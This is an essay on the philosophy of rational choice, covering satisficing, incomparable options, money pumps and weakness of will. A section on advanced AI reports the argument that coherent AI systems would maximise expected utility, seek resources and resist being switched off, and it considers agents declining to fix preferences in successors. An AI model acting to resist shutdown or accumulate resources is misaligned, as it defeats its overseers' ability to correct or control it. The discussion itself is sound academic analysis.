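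A critic can accept both newspaper cases but say that these reasons only break ties. Slote thinks this position is unstable, because if lack of need counts for something, it is unclear why it should never outweigh even a small gain in well-being. I think he is right that a reason with any ordinary weight should sometimes outweigh a small enough pleasure, and the snack may be a case of that. The wish is harder for him because he chose it as a case where the hero gives up a great deal, and a reason that outweighs a chocolate bar might not outweigh a fortune.

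If lack of need does outweigh the fortune, Pettit has his answer, but it becomes doubtful that the hero judges the declined option better. Slote makes this point when he considers whether moderation is a form of akrasia, distinguishing the results of a choice from the act of choosing. Having great wealth would be better for the hero than having moderate wealth, but the hero still thinks that choosing moderate wealth is the best thing for him to do, just as someone who sacrifices her own interests for others may think that she did the best thing she could. On this account, the hero follows his better judgement. He passes up what would benefit him most, but that would mean passing up what he judges best only if he weighed nothing but his own benefit.

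### Parts of a life and the whole of it

Schmidtz accepts that people often rationally settle for less, and explains this by distinguishing local from global optimising. A local optimiser tries to make one part of her life, such as her house or career, go as well as possible, while a global optimiser tries to do this for her life as a whole. Insisting on the best in every part would take time and money from other parts that matter more to her, so a global optimiser will often satisfice locally.

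Settling for a satisfactory option can make sense even when finding a better one takes no searching. Suppose a woman has just moved into a satisfactory house when a slightly better one, which she can see from her window, comes up for sale across the street. Moving is expensive, and she benefits from a house only by living in it for a while. If she moved every month, she would keep paying for better housing without ever enjoying it. Schmidtz thinks that jobs and marriages are similar, since some of their rewards come only to people who have stopped looking for something better. The woman judges the other house better *as a house*, but she does not judge that moving there would be better, so she has not declined what she thinks best.

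Schmidtz holds that satisficing can be valuable only as a means, because giving up an outcome you prefer always calls for an explanation. Slote (2009), in *Two Views of Satisficing*, attributes this view to many economists and philosophers, who allow satisficing where maximising is impossible or where settling for less in one area serves the best result overall. The snack doesn't fit this description well, because leaving it in the refrigerator doesn't make anything else in the office worker's day go better.

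Schmidtz also thinks that Slote conflates satisficing with moderation. Moderation concerns how much a person wants, whereas satisficing is a way of pursuing it. A man who will settle for nothing less than a million dollars by the age of thirty, and who stops once he has it, is satisficing with immoderate wants. Someone who wants only a small house and a garden may look for the best possible way to get them, in which case she is optimising with moderate wants.

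The distinction matters for another of Slote's examples, a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother but has no desire to be as good a lawyer as she possibly can. Slote says this makes sense even if more devotion to the law would not damage the rest of her life. Schmidtz replies that Slote hasn't explained what sense it makes, and offers several explanations. She may want time for her children. Her mother's standard may be concrete enough to aim at, while "the best possible lawyer" is not, or it may be a step towards a higher one. She may value moderation for its own sake, perhaps because a less extravagant life leaves more room for thought. On any of these explanations, her choice is rational and she isn't turning down what she judges best.

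Suppose a pill would make a lawyer the best she could be, at no cost and with no effect on anything else, and she won't take it. Slote can say that she admits she would be better off but doesn't care. Schmidtz would ask what her reason was, since he holds that a choice is rational only if the agent did not recognise clearly better reasons for an alternative.

### Whether satisficing is optimising for something else

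In *Satisficing and optimality*, Byron (1998) argued that satisficing has no consistent place in instrumentalist theories of rationality as philosophers commonly understand them. On these theories, practical reason serves ends the agent already has, chiefly by finding means to them.

For an instrumentalist, satisficing is either a form of optimising or has no claim to be rational. An agent might choose a merely satisfactory means because it leaves more time or money for her other ends, but then it is the best means to her ends taken together, and she is optimising. She might instead have the end of being comfortable and no richer than that. Moderate wealth then achieves her end completely, so great wealth is not a better means to it, and she is again optimising. If the satisfactory means serves none of her ends better, an instrumentalist can give no reason to choose it over the better means.

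This is a strong argument against anyone who defends satisficing and holds that reason only serves our ends. It has less force against Slote, who does not treat "I have no need of it" as a claim about means. Byron allows that this instrumental view of rationality, though common, may not be correct.

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, suggests that the two sides have partly been arguing about different things. He describes two people who know all their options and how they rank. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because of a countervailing consideration, such as that the better option would violate someone's rights. Suzy has no such consideration. She aims at a good enough amount for its own sake, and takes the lesser option because it gives her that. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for what Suzy does, and argues that the existing defences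 of satisficing either support only people like Mary or fail to show which of the two they support.

Slote's examples support this. The seller who dislikes grubbing and the hero who thinks great wealth is too much are both closer to Mary. Someone who declines a snack only because he has had enough might be a real Suzy, but his is also the case where it is least clear that the declined option was a good thing. Tucker doesn't conclude that Suzy is irrational. He thinks the leading objections to her fail too, and calls the result a kind of stalemate.

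### Reasons that permit without requiring

Tucker breaks one of those objections, which is close to Pettit's, into two premises. The first is that having a better option always gives you some reason to take it. The second is that if you have a reason to take an option, you can appropriately decline it only if you have a countervailing consideration. It follows that Suzy always chooses badly.

The philosopher Joshua Gert draws a distinction that casts doubt on the second premise. He holds that reasons have two kinds of strength. A reason's requiring strength is its power to make it irrational not to act on it, and its justifying strength is its power to make rational an act that would otherwise be irrational. A reason can have great justifying strength but little or no requiring strength. For example, a doctor can rationally give up a comfortable life to work in a famine zone, because the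 lives she can save justify a very large sacrifice, but she wouldn't be irrational to stay at home, whatever we think of her morally.

On this view, an act is rationally permissible when the reasons for it have at least as much justifying strength as the reasons against it have requiring strength. Suppose the pleasure of a snack has a justifying strength of 3 and a requiring strength of 0, while the nuisance of walking down the corridor to get it has a requiring strength of 2. Fetching the snack is rational because 3 is more than 2. Staying put is also rational, and would be even if the snack were within reach, because nothing requires you to eat it. This explanation doesn't need a hidden reason against the snack, since you can think it would be better for you without concluding that, overall, you should have it.

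The distinction allows Suzy's choice to be rational, but it does not show that her own well-being is a reason that permits without requiring. The famine case is persuasive because the benefits go to other people. It seems much less plausible that a person could rationally refuse $90,000 and take $80,000 for no reason, and Slote doesn't think so either. His defender would have to say that benefits to oneself lose their requiring strength once one has enough, and that the extra $10,000 keeps some because the seller may yet need it. That matches Slote's verdicts quite well, but his defender would still have to explain why having enough should reduce that strength.

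### The moral version

Slote applied the idea to ethics. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and most say that we must always produce the best results we can. Under Slote's satisficing consequentialism, an act is right if and only if its consequences are good enough compared with those of the other acts open to the agent. He thought this closer to ordinary morality, which he believed sometimes lets us do less good than we could, even when doing more would require no sacrifice.

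*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". It can mean an absolute level, so that an agent has no duty to improve a situation already above it. It can also mean a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement the agent could make, so that she must always make some improvement if she can.

Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing theories permit people to prevent good outcomes gratuitously. For example, a bystander might damage the engine of a lifeboat that is about to rescue ten people, so that it reaches only eight. Nobody gains from this. Yet if saving eight lives is good enough, or if 80 per cent of the best result is, she has acted rightly, which hardly anyone will accept. The theories were supposed to excuse people from doing more good, but they also allow people to prevent good that would have happened without them.

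Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to repair the theory by limiting the effort it demands. According to Slater's description in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, morality can demand only so much willpower from an agent, but she must do as much good as she can with the effort she does make. This rules out the bystander's sabotage, because leaving the engine alone would have taken no more effort. Slater argues that the repaired theory is still unsatisfactory. *When Enough Is Not Enough* instead proposes a minimum ratio of benefit to burden, but a ratio alone would not rule out the sabotage, because saving eight lives with almost no trouble gives a very high ratio.

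Under both proposals, an agent is excused from the best act because of what it would demand of her. Such demands are a countervailing consideration, like Mary's, so they don't support Slote's original claim about greater goods that require no sacrifice from the agent.

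## Choosing when no option is best

Slote's wisher and house seller knew which outcome would leave them better off. A graduate choosing between a job at a law firm and a place in an orchestra may look into both carefully and still judge neither better. She can't fall short of the best option if there isn't one, but it is less obvious how she can choose rationally, or whether a utility function can describe her preferences.

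### Ties and gaps

In an old story named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a hungry donkey stands midway between two identical piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to one rather than the other. Utility maximisation handles this case easily. The piles have equal utility and both are better than starving, so the donkey maximises utility by eating from either.

A small improvement to one option shows how the graduate's case differs. Call the law job A, the orchestra B, and the same law job with an extra $1,000 a year A+. She prefers A+ to A, so if A and B were tied, she would also prefer A+ to B. But $1,000 a year probably won't settle a choice between law and music, and if it doesn't, A and B were not tied. Her preferences are then incomplete, because they leave A and B unranked. No utility function fits them, because B would need the same number as A and also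 the same number as A+, which must be higher than A's.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson runs the same test in the other direction, making one option slightly worse. He thinks completeness would have no practical content without a test of this kind. If we relabelled all of an agent's ties as gaps and changed nothing else, she would be no easier to exploit.

A gap need not survive every improvement. The graduate might well choose law for an extra $200,000.

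She might also have a complete ranking without knowing what it is. Ordinary uncertainty about how the careers would turn out can't explain her hesitation, because if A and B had the same expected utility, adding $1,000 to every outcome of A would make A+ better than B. Uncertainty about how much music matters compared with money is harder to rule out. The philosopher John Broome has suggested instead that "better" is vague, so that it is neither true nor false that the orchestra is the better career. On all these accounts, she will hesitate over A+ as well as over A, so the test rules out an ordinary tie but doesn't show which account is right.

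### Raz and Chang on hard comparisons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who discussed a choice between law and music in 1986, called such options incommensurable. On his account, neither is better than the other, but they are not equally good either. The mark of incommensurability is that something could be better than one option without being better than the other. Raz thought that reasons often make several options eligible without determining which to choose. Once the graduate knows that both careers are worth pursuing, she need not reason further and can choose the one she wants.

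Ruth Chang argues that the options are comparable after all. To "better", "worse" and "equally good" she adds a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but they don't seem equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't be more creative than Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, though, so those two are comparable. If the sculptor improved in tiny steps, he would eventually be as creative as Michelangelo. Chang thinks no tiny step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

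Critics reply that this works like the ancient argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. If removing grains one at a time can eventually leave no heap, many small changes might also make comparable options incomparable. I don't think the example settles the question. Chang's view does differ on what the graduate can do next, because it holds that committing herself to music can itself give her a reason she lacked before.

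For decision theory the two views have the same consequence. The graduate's preferences violate completeness whether her options are incommensurable or on a par.

### Optimal and maximal options

Amartya Sen showed in 1997 how someone like her can still choose rationally. He distinguished two things that "choosing the best" might mean:

- An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every available alternative.
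- An option is maximal if no available alternative is better than it.

Every optimal option is maximal. If the agent can rank everything, every maximal option is also optimal, which is why the difference rarely comes up in economics. When the graduate chooses between A and B, both are maximal and neither is optimal. If the firm adds A+, which she prefers to A, then A is no longer maximal, but A+ and B are. Sen read Buridan's story in this way too. If the donkey can't rank the piles at all, both are maximal and neither is optimal. Starving isn't maximal, because either pile is better.

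When no option is best, an agent can still choose any option to which she prefers no alternative. A finite list will always contain at least one such option, so long as her preferences don't run in a circle. If she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, she would prefer another option to each of the three.

Choosing a maximal option is neither satisficing nor akrasia, because the graduate never takes an option when she prefers another available one. But she can look irrational to an observer who sees only her choices. She might pick A over B one year and B over A+ another year. Since she would also pick A+ over A, her observed choices would form a cycle.

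### The money pump for completeness

A more serious objection is that incomplete preferences can leave her worse off by her own standards. Suppose a recruiter holds her offers and tells her in advance what he will propose. She starts with the law job, A. He will let her swap it for the orchestra, B, and then swap B for A−, which is the law job at $1,000 a year less. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may accept both swaps. She then has A−, though she could have kept A by refusing. Chang suggested a case of this form in 1997.

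This money pump is weaker than the usual one against circular preferences. In Gustafsson's example of the usual pump, a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he has his original contract and $60 less. The professor prefers making each swap to refusing it, but the graduate has no such preference about either of hers, so she might stop at B and the recruiter would gain nothing.

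Gustafsson therefore builds a pump in which she has to pay. It relies on a principle of caution. She should not pass up a sure thing for a course that might leave her, through choices that are not irrational, with something worse and can't leave her with anything she prefers. By this principle she should refuse the recruiter's first swap, since it could end in A− and couldn't end in anything better than A. But now suppose that she holds A and he makes four proposals in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

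1. swap A for A−, the law job at $1,000 less;
2. swap A for A−−, the law job at $2,000 less;
3. swap A for B, the orchestra;
4. swap A for B−, the orchestra at $1,000 less.

If she refuses all four, she keeps A. She reasons backwards from the fourth proposal, which she might accept or refuse because she can't rank A against B−. At the third, accepting gives her B for certain, while refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse, or with A, which isn't better. So she would accept. At the second, she would be choosing between A−− and B, and again might accept or refuse. At the first, accepting gives her A− for certain, while refusing might leave her with A−−, which is worse, or with B, which isn't better. Caution therefore leads her to accept A−, which pays $1,000 a year less than A, the job offer she already had.

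### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a simple solution. The agent adopts a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. In the two-swap case, after giving up A for B, she refuses A− and keeps B. She doesn't act against any preference, because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

The policy also defeats the four proposals. If she reaches the fourth, she has turned down B, so she won't take B− and will keep A. If she reaches the second, she has turned down A−, so she won't take A−−. She therefore knows at the outset that refusing will leave her with A or B. A is better than A− and B is no worse than A−, so she refuses.

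Thornley argues that the policy will never force her to take something she likes less than another available option, if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what she will be offered, and she looks ahead. Suppose she has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy rules out B because she prefers A to B. That leaves C, even though she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she also prefers A to C. She therefore likes both remaining options less than A, and if she had looked ahead, she would not have turned A down.

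Gustafsson argues against policies of this kind. When the graduate chooses between B and A−, A is gone, and in his view only the options still open to her should guide her. Suppose a second graduate has the same preferences and faces the same choice, but was never offered A. Thornley's policy forbids only the first graduate to take A−, which is hard to explain if both now have the same options. Gustafsson also holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Since taking A− over B isn't irrational, he concludes that the earlier swap was.

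This seems to me a good argument that she would not be irrational to break the policy at the last step, but a much weaker one that she will break it. People who honour sunk costs go wrong because they act against their current preferences, for example by sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The graduate has no preference between B and A−, so she can choose between them on the basis of her history, or by tossing a coin, without acting against her preferences. The professor with circular preferences, by contrast, could escape the dean by sticking to a plan only if he refused a contract he preferred at the time.

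Under Thornley's policy, the agent also considers only the options she has already turned down. Suppose she holds A and knows that swapping it for B will let her swap B for A+. If she keeps A, she has turned down nothing better, yet she could have had A+. Thornley covers this case in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* with a broader rule he calls Caprice. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. She then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences, which are maximal in Sen's terms, and carries out the one she chose.

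### Acting as if the preferences were complete

Several people objected that an agent who follows such a rule has effectively completed her preferences. Once the graduate has swapped A for B, she will refuse A− whenever the recruiter proposes it, as if she preferred B to A−. If she remembers enough past choices, they might fill every gap in her preferences.

Thornley concedes that an agent's preferences could become complete over time, but only once it has faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take very long or never happen. Until then, it can behave differently from an agent with complete preferences. If the graduate chooses between B and A− without an earlier offer of A, she may take A−, whereas someone who really preferred the orchestra would not.

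The objection is stronger when choices add up. Take an agent who wants apples and bananas, and who prefers one basket to another only if it has at least as many of both and more of one. On Monday it can have one apple or one banana, and on Tuesday two apples or one banana. It has no preference in either choice taken alone. But an apple on Monday and a banana on Tuesday make a basket of one of each, and the reverse order would have given it two apples and a banana. If it plans ahead, it will avoid that combination. Three plans remain, and each is what a maximiser with some fixed exchange rate would do:

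| Monday | Tuesday | Basket | A maximiser would do this if a banana is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | two apples | 3 apples | at most one apple |
| banana | two apples | 2 apples, 1 banana | between one and two apples |
| banana | banana | 2 bananas | at least two apples |

If an agent judges plans by their expected value on each of several scales, and can randomise between plans, then any plan that no other plan beats also maximises some weighted sum of those scales. So an agent with incomplete preferences that plans well over a long period will look like an expected-utility maximiser over that period.

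The agent has no exchange rate fixed in advance. Two agents with identical preferences could therefore settle on different plans, and nobody could predict which from their preferences alone. Whether this difference from a maximiser matters depends on why someone wanted to know if the agent was one.

### Must an advanced AI maximise expected utility?

Some AI safety researchers have studied whether agents must maximise expected utility because they hoped to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with the reasonable question of why an AI should care that expected utility is popular in textbooks. Defenders of expected utility answer that agents defeat themselves if they don't act as if they had consistent utilities and probabilities. Their standard example is a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to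 mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, so he ends up with the pizza he started with and one penny less.

His strategy is dominated, which means that another available strategy does better in some way he cares about and worse in none. The defenders cite mathematical results, often called coherence theorems, which they take to show that any agent that avoids dominated strategies acts like an expected-utility maximiser. They argue that a sufficiently advanced AI wouldn't pursue dominated strategies, so it will act like an expected-utility maximiser too. Many then infer that it will seek resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

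In 2023 Thornley argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem concern agents who satisfy certain axioms, and neither mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book results show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these results concern an agent's degrees of belief and place no limits on its preferences. The closest candidate is the complete class theorem. Roughly, it shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

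The remaining argument uses money pumps, but Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms all assume completeness. His argument for completeness needs about ten premises, including the claim that past choices don't matter, so it is not a theorem either. His arguments also concern what rationality requires, whereas the AI argument is a prediction about how machines will behave. A designer could build Thornley's policy into a machine even if philosophers agreed that breaking it would be rational.

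Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's main proponents, replied that the missing theorem was easy to supply. He would pump an agent with circular preferences for pennies. If an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a pump, and the agent shouldn't object because it had no preference. Adding the complete class theorem would then, he argued, give the result. But an agent without a preference can refuse a swap as well as accept it, and under the policy it refuses the harmful ones. Thornley added that the pump for circular preferences shows only that preferences must not be circular, which is a weaker condition than the transitivity the theorem needs.

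Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which never pursues a dominated strategy either, because it wants nothing. He asked for a concrete case of something powerful that steers the future, isn't dominated, and doesn't look like a maximiser. Thornley answered that an agent can be as powerful as we like and still have a gap between two of its options. Unlike a rock, the apple-and-banana agent has preferences and will work hard for more of both fruits. Still, the example shows only that such agents are possible. Yudkowsky could accept it and say that the systems companies build will be closer to maximisers. Thornley agreed with another critic that this may well be true of the most powerful agents people could build without understanding them precisely.

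Others thought that Thornley had overstated a familiar point. One critic wrote that any plain-English statement of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions, and that people had already noticed that an agent can avoid exploitation without having preferences about everything. Still, this critic and Thornley agreed that anyone who argues that an advanced AI will pursue goals single-mindedly needs a further reason to expect it to have such goals.

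### A contract over pizza

John Wentworth once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences need not be exploitable. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that this was a mistake, because such an agent would gain by completing its preferences. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
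|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either one. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, even though switching to anchovy and then to pepperoni would get them a pizza they both prefer.

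John and David do better with a contract. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With their vetoes they accept neither trade, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they contract to give up these vetoes, they end with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. The contract makes the pair rank the toppings by their combined utility, as a single maximiser would.

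The right terms depend on the odds. If the friends start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, a full waiver lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising instead. If David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third, the pair have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom, and both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, since an agent with them can expect to do better by changing them. They present the argument as a sketch and note that it assumes both friends have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

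Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the gain comes from giving up a bad rule, not from completing the preferences. If the pair knew that pepperoni would follow, they could accept anchovy on the way, as Caprice recommends, without a contract. If they couldn't see beyond the current offer, they would never learn what they had missed and would feel no pressure to change. Thornley accepts there is a real possibility that an outside designer or a training process would still complete their preferences for them.

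Wentworth answered that the difficulty arises because even agents who plan ahead may not know which trades they will get, so small decision trees with every offer marked are a poor model of the world. I think this is the best objection to Thornley's rules in their simplest form, and Thornley later wrote that he had become less sure that advanced AI would know its trades in advance. But if the friends know the odds, they can compare whole plans by their average results and reject the double veto because another plan is better for both. They would then act as if they were maximising some weighted sum, much as the apple-and-banana agent did, without having settled the weights beforehand. If they don't know the odds, they may miss a good pizza, but so may a maximiser with bad estimates.

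### Whether exploitation would push AI towards maximising

The argument also assumes that an advanced AI will avoid being exploitable. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts this. He rejects the argument even though he accepts that money pumps support transitivity, independence and, contrary to Thornley, completeness.

One problem is that nobody has found a real money pump against agents who violate continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, however small. This may be unwise, but the agent doesn't lose for certain, since it gets a lower risk for its penny.

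Bales also points out that successful organisations can be exploitable. On a board of three, one director might rank three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards vote this way even though their companies face fierce competition, presumably because nobody is trying to exploit them or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. Someone with those advantages could usually lie to the agent or threaten it instead, and satisfying the axioms would not protect it.

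Satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory has drawbacks. Exact expected-utility calculations are intractable in detailed models of the world, and engineers could use the same effort to improve a system in other ways. An AI with circular preferences might also not want to fix them in a successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with a consistent ranking must reverse or drop at least one of those preferences. The successor might then use resources to get A instead of C. Because the original AI prefers C to A, it would rather the resources were wasted than used this way.

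Bales still supports a weaker claim, that pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems somewhat closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations that they meet often and where someone might realistically exploit them. Even a system that did maximise expected utility could have almost any goals, so we would need to know its goals to predict its behaviour.

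## Acting against one's better judgement

Unlike the graduate who can't rank law against music, the teacher on her sofa judges one option best. If she is free to get up and still thinks she should, neither a low aspiration level nor incomplete preferences explain why she stays.

### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that nobody really acts against their better judgement. Most people believe that someone can know what is best and be able to do it, yet do something else because he is overcome by pleasure. Socrates asks them to accept that things are good in so far as they are pleasant and bad in so far as they are painful. If so, the man overcome by pleasure did something bad because he was overcome by something good. Socrates can make sense of this only if the man accepted a larger amount of bad for a smaller amount of good, which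 nobody would do knowingly. He must have misjudged the amounts, because a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than a distant one, as a nearby house does. Socrates says that "a knowledge of measurement" would save us from such errors.

Suppose tonight's television will give the teacher 3 units of pleasure, and tomorrow's rush to finish the papers will cause her 5 units of displeasure. Socrates would say that she keeps watching because the displeasure is further away and so looks smaller to her than the pleasure. This may well be true on some evenings. But she could measure both amounts correctly and still want the nearer pleasure more. Socrates excludes this only by assuming that people always most want what they think will bring them the most pleasure on balance.

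Aristotle accepted that people act against what they know, and he tried to explain how. Someone can have knowledge without using it, as a sleeping geometer does. Aristotle compared the akratic person to a drunk who mutters the verses of Empedocles correctly without thinking about what they mean. Passion can put a sober person in a similar state, so that he says "I shouldn't be doing this" without the thought affecting him.

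Scholars still disagree about what Aristotle meant. On this reading he concedes a good deal to Socrates, since he accepts that nobody acts against knowledge they are fully using at the time. But the teacher may not be like the drunk at all. She may be able to say how many papers are left, work out that she will have to get up at five to finish them, and tell a friend on the phone that she is being silly. If so, she is using her knowledge about as fully as anyone does.

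### Hare's argument that sincere judgement entails action

R. M. Hare reached Socrates' conclusion in the 1950s from a theory of what the word "ought" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, which has five steps:

1. The function of a judgement such as "I ought to grade the papers" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgement guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
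3. No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me grade the papers".
4. Anyone who sincerely accepts a judgement must also accept what it entails, so the teacher who accepts that she ought to grade must accept the command.
5. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.

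It follows that if the teacher can grade the papers now and doesn't, she does not really judge that she ought to. Hare thinks the meaning of "ought" guarantees this, so her behaviour is more than good evidence of her judgement.

That leaves Hare two ways to explain apparent counterexamples. Some agents are unable to do what they say they ought to do. Hare thought this was true of Medea, who says in Euripides' play that her fury is stronger than her better thoughts. Other agents use "ought" as if in inverted commas, to report other people's opinion.

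People who act against their stated judgement are sometimes unable to resist temptation, and sometimes they are only repeating a rule they don't accept themselves, but these explanations don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin described a dinner at his college's High Table where an ice-cream bombe was cut into one segment for each diner, and he took two. He didn't snatch at the ice cream or wolf it down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. His calm makes it hard to believe that he was helpless, and he may well have believed himself that everyone should have one piece.

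The fifth step of Hare's argument, which he called a tautology, looks like the weakest, because a person who accepts a command may intend to obey it and then fail to. Alfred Mele's *Weakness of the Will* (2005) examines a similar argument that puts an intention between the judgement and the act. According to that argument, anyone who believes it best to do something now thereby intends to do it now, and anyone who intends to do something now but doesn't do it is unable to, so whatever she does instead is not free.

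Mele finds a counterexample to each claim. A baseball pitcher who is able to throw a strike may aim for one and miss. A dieter believes that he should order a salad but orders a steak. Even if he couldn't order the salad, he might have been able to order a hamburger, so we would need a further argument that he was compelled to order the steak. The best counterexample is a compulsive hand-washer who believes it would be best not to wash now but washes anyway. Hare's defenders can agree that she isn't free, but she is washing intentionally. If her belief guaranteed a matching intention, she would have to intend both to wash and not to wash. It is much more plausible that she has the belief without the intention.

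Hare thought that his critics would have to give up the idea that value judgements guide conduct. Without that idea, he said, choosing what you think is the worst option would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up another. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, agrees that the idea should be kept. If judgements of what is best had no special connection with action, they would matter to someone's decisions only if she happened to care about doing what is best, just as judgements of what is chic matter only to people who care about being chic. But people usually work out what is best in order to settle what to do. A good account of the teacher therefore needs a link between judging and acting, though a looser one than Hare's.

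### Davidson's two kinds of judgement

Donald Davidson tried to provide one in 1970. He called akrasia "incontinence" and defined it in three parts. An agent who does b acts incontinently if and only if:

- (a) she does b intentionally;
- (b) she believes that she could do something else, a, instead;
- (c) she judges that, all things considered, a would be better than b.

Condition (a) excludes accidents. If a man decides not to turn on the light in his baby's room, but a violent sneeze throws his arm against the switch, he hasn't acted incontinently. Condition (c) doesn't require a moral judgement. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up may spoil his night's sleep, so he judges that it would be better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong for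 him, and he wearily gets up, acting against his better judgement without yielding to pleasure.

Davidson said that nobody could prove that there are such actions, but that he was absolutely certain there are. They are puzzling because he also found it hard to deny his two principles linking judgement, desire and action, which in full are:

- P1: If an agent wants to do a more than b, and thinks she is free to do either, she will do a if she intentionally does one of them.
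- P2: If an agent judges that a would be better than b, she wants to do a more than b.

The teacher judges grading better than watching television, so by P2 she wants to grade more than she wants to watch. She thinks she is free to do either, so by P1, if she intentionally does one of them, she will grade. Together, the two principles imply that she can't be intentionally watching television, but she is.

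Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered" in condition (c), which do not appear in P2. He noticed that when people weigh reasons, each reason supports a conclusion only relative to itself. The same is true of evidence about the weather. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain and a red evening sky makes it almost certain to stay dry, but someone who sees both can't conclude that it will almost certainly rain and almost certainly not. The "almost certainly" belongs to the connection between the evidence and the rain. Davidson treats reasons for action the same way, so on his account the teacher might make these four judgements:

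- in light of the fact that her students need their papers back, grading is better;
- in light of the fact that she is tired, television is better;
- in light of everything she considers relevant, grading is better;
- television is better.

Only the last of these is unconditional. The judgement based on everything she considers relevant is still conditional, because it states how a body of reasons bears on a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares her to Hercule Poirot, who might think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Davidson identifies her better judgement with this comprehensive but conditional one. P1 and P2 concern unconditional judgements, so she can act against her better judgement without violating either.

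The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* point out that, on Davidson's account, the incontinent agent not only fails to conclude that grading is better but must also have concluded unconditionally that watching television is better, since she watches it intentionally. The four judgements don't contradict one another, but Davidson thinks it is irrational to hold them together. Doing so violates his principle of continence, which tells an agent to do what she judges best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available to her. Her enjoyment of television gives her a reason to watch it but, in her own view, no reason to watch it instead of grading, and Davidson says that she will find something "surd", or senseless, in her own behaviour.

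### Sam and the bottle of wine

Bratman tested this solution with the example of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, though he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend says that Sam's reasons for abstaining are obviously stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think that: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

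Poirot holds back because he may need more evidence, but Sam isn't waiting for anything. He seems to have reached the unconditional judgement that abstaining is better, and P1 and P2 together imply that he then can't intentionally drink. Davidson didn't insist on the exact wording of the two principles, but the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia conclude that he very probably thought such a case impossible.

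Davidson has to attribute to Sam the judgement that drinking is best, but Sam has just denied that he thinks so. A defender of Davidson could reply that when Sam says "it would be best to abstain", he is only reporting what his reasons support. The defender would then be reinterpreting a sincere statement because a theory requires it, as Hare did with inverted commas.

A better reason to doubt Sam is that people can be confused about their own judgements or change their minds. Sam may have changed his view of what was best while tempted, as the teacher might have done by nine o'clock, and gone back to his old view afterwards. This would be a judgement shift, not akrasia. In *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Tenenbaum complains that philosophers have usually just assumed that akrasia exists. He argues that what an agent says is only one piece of evidence about what she judges, and that it isn't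 clear why it should count for more than what she does.

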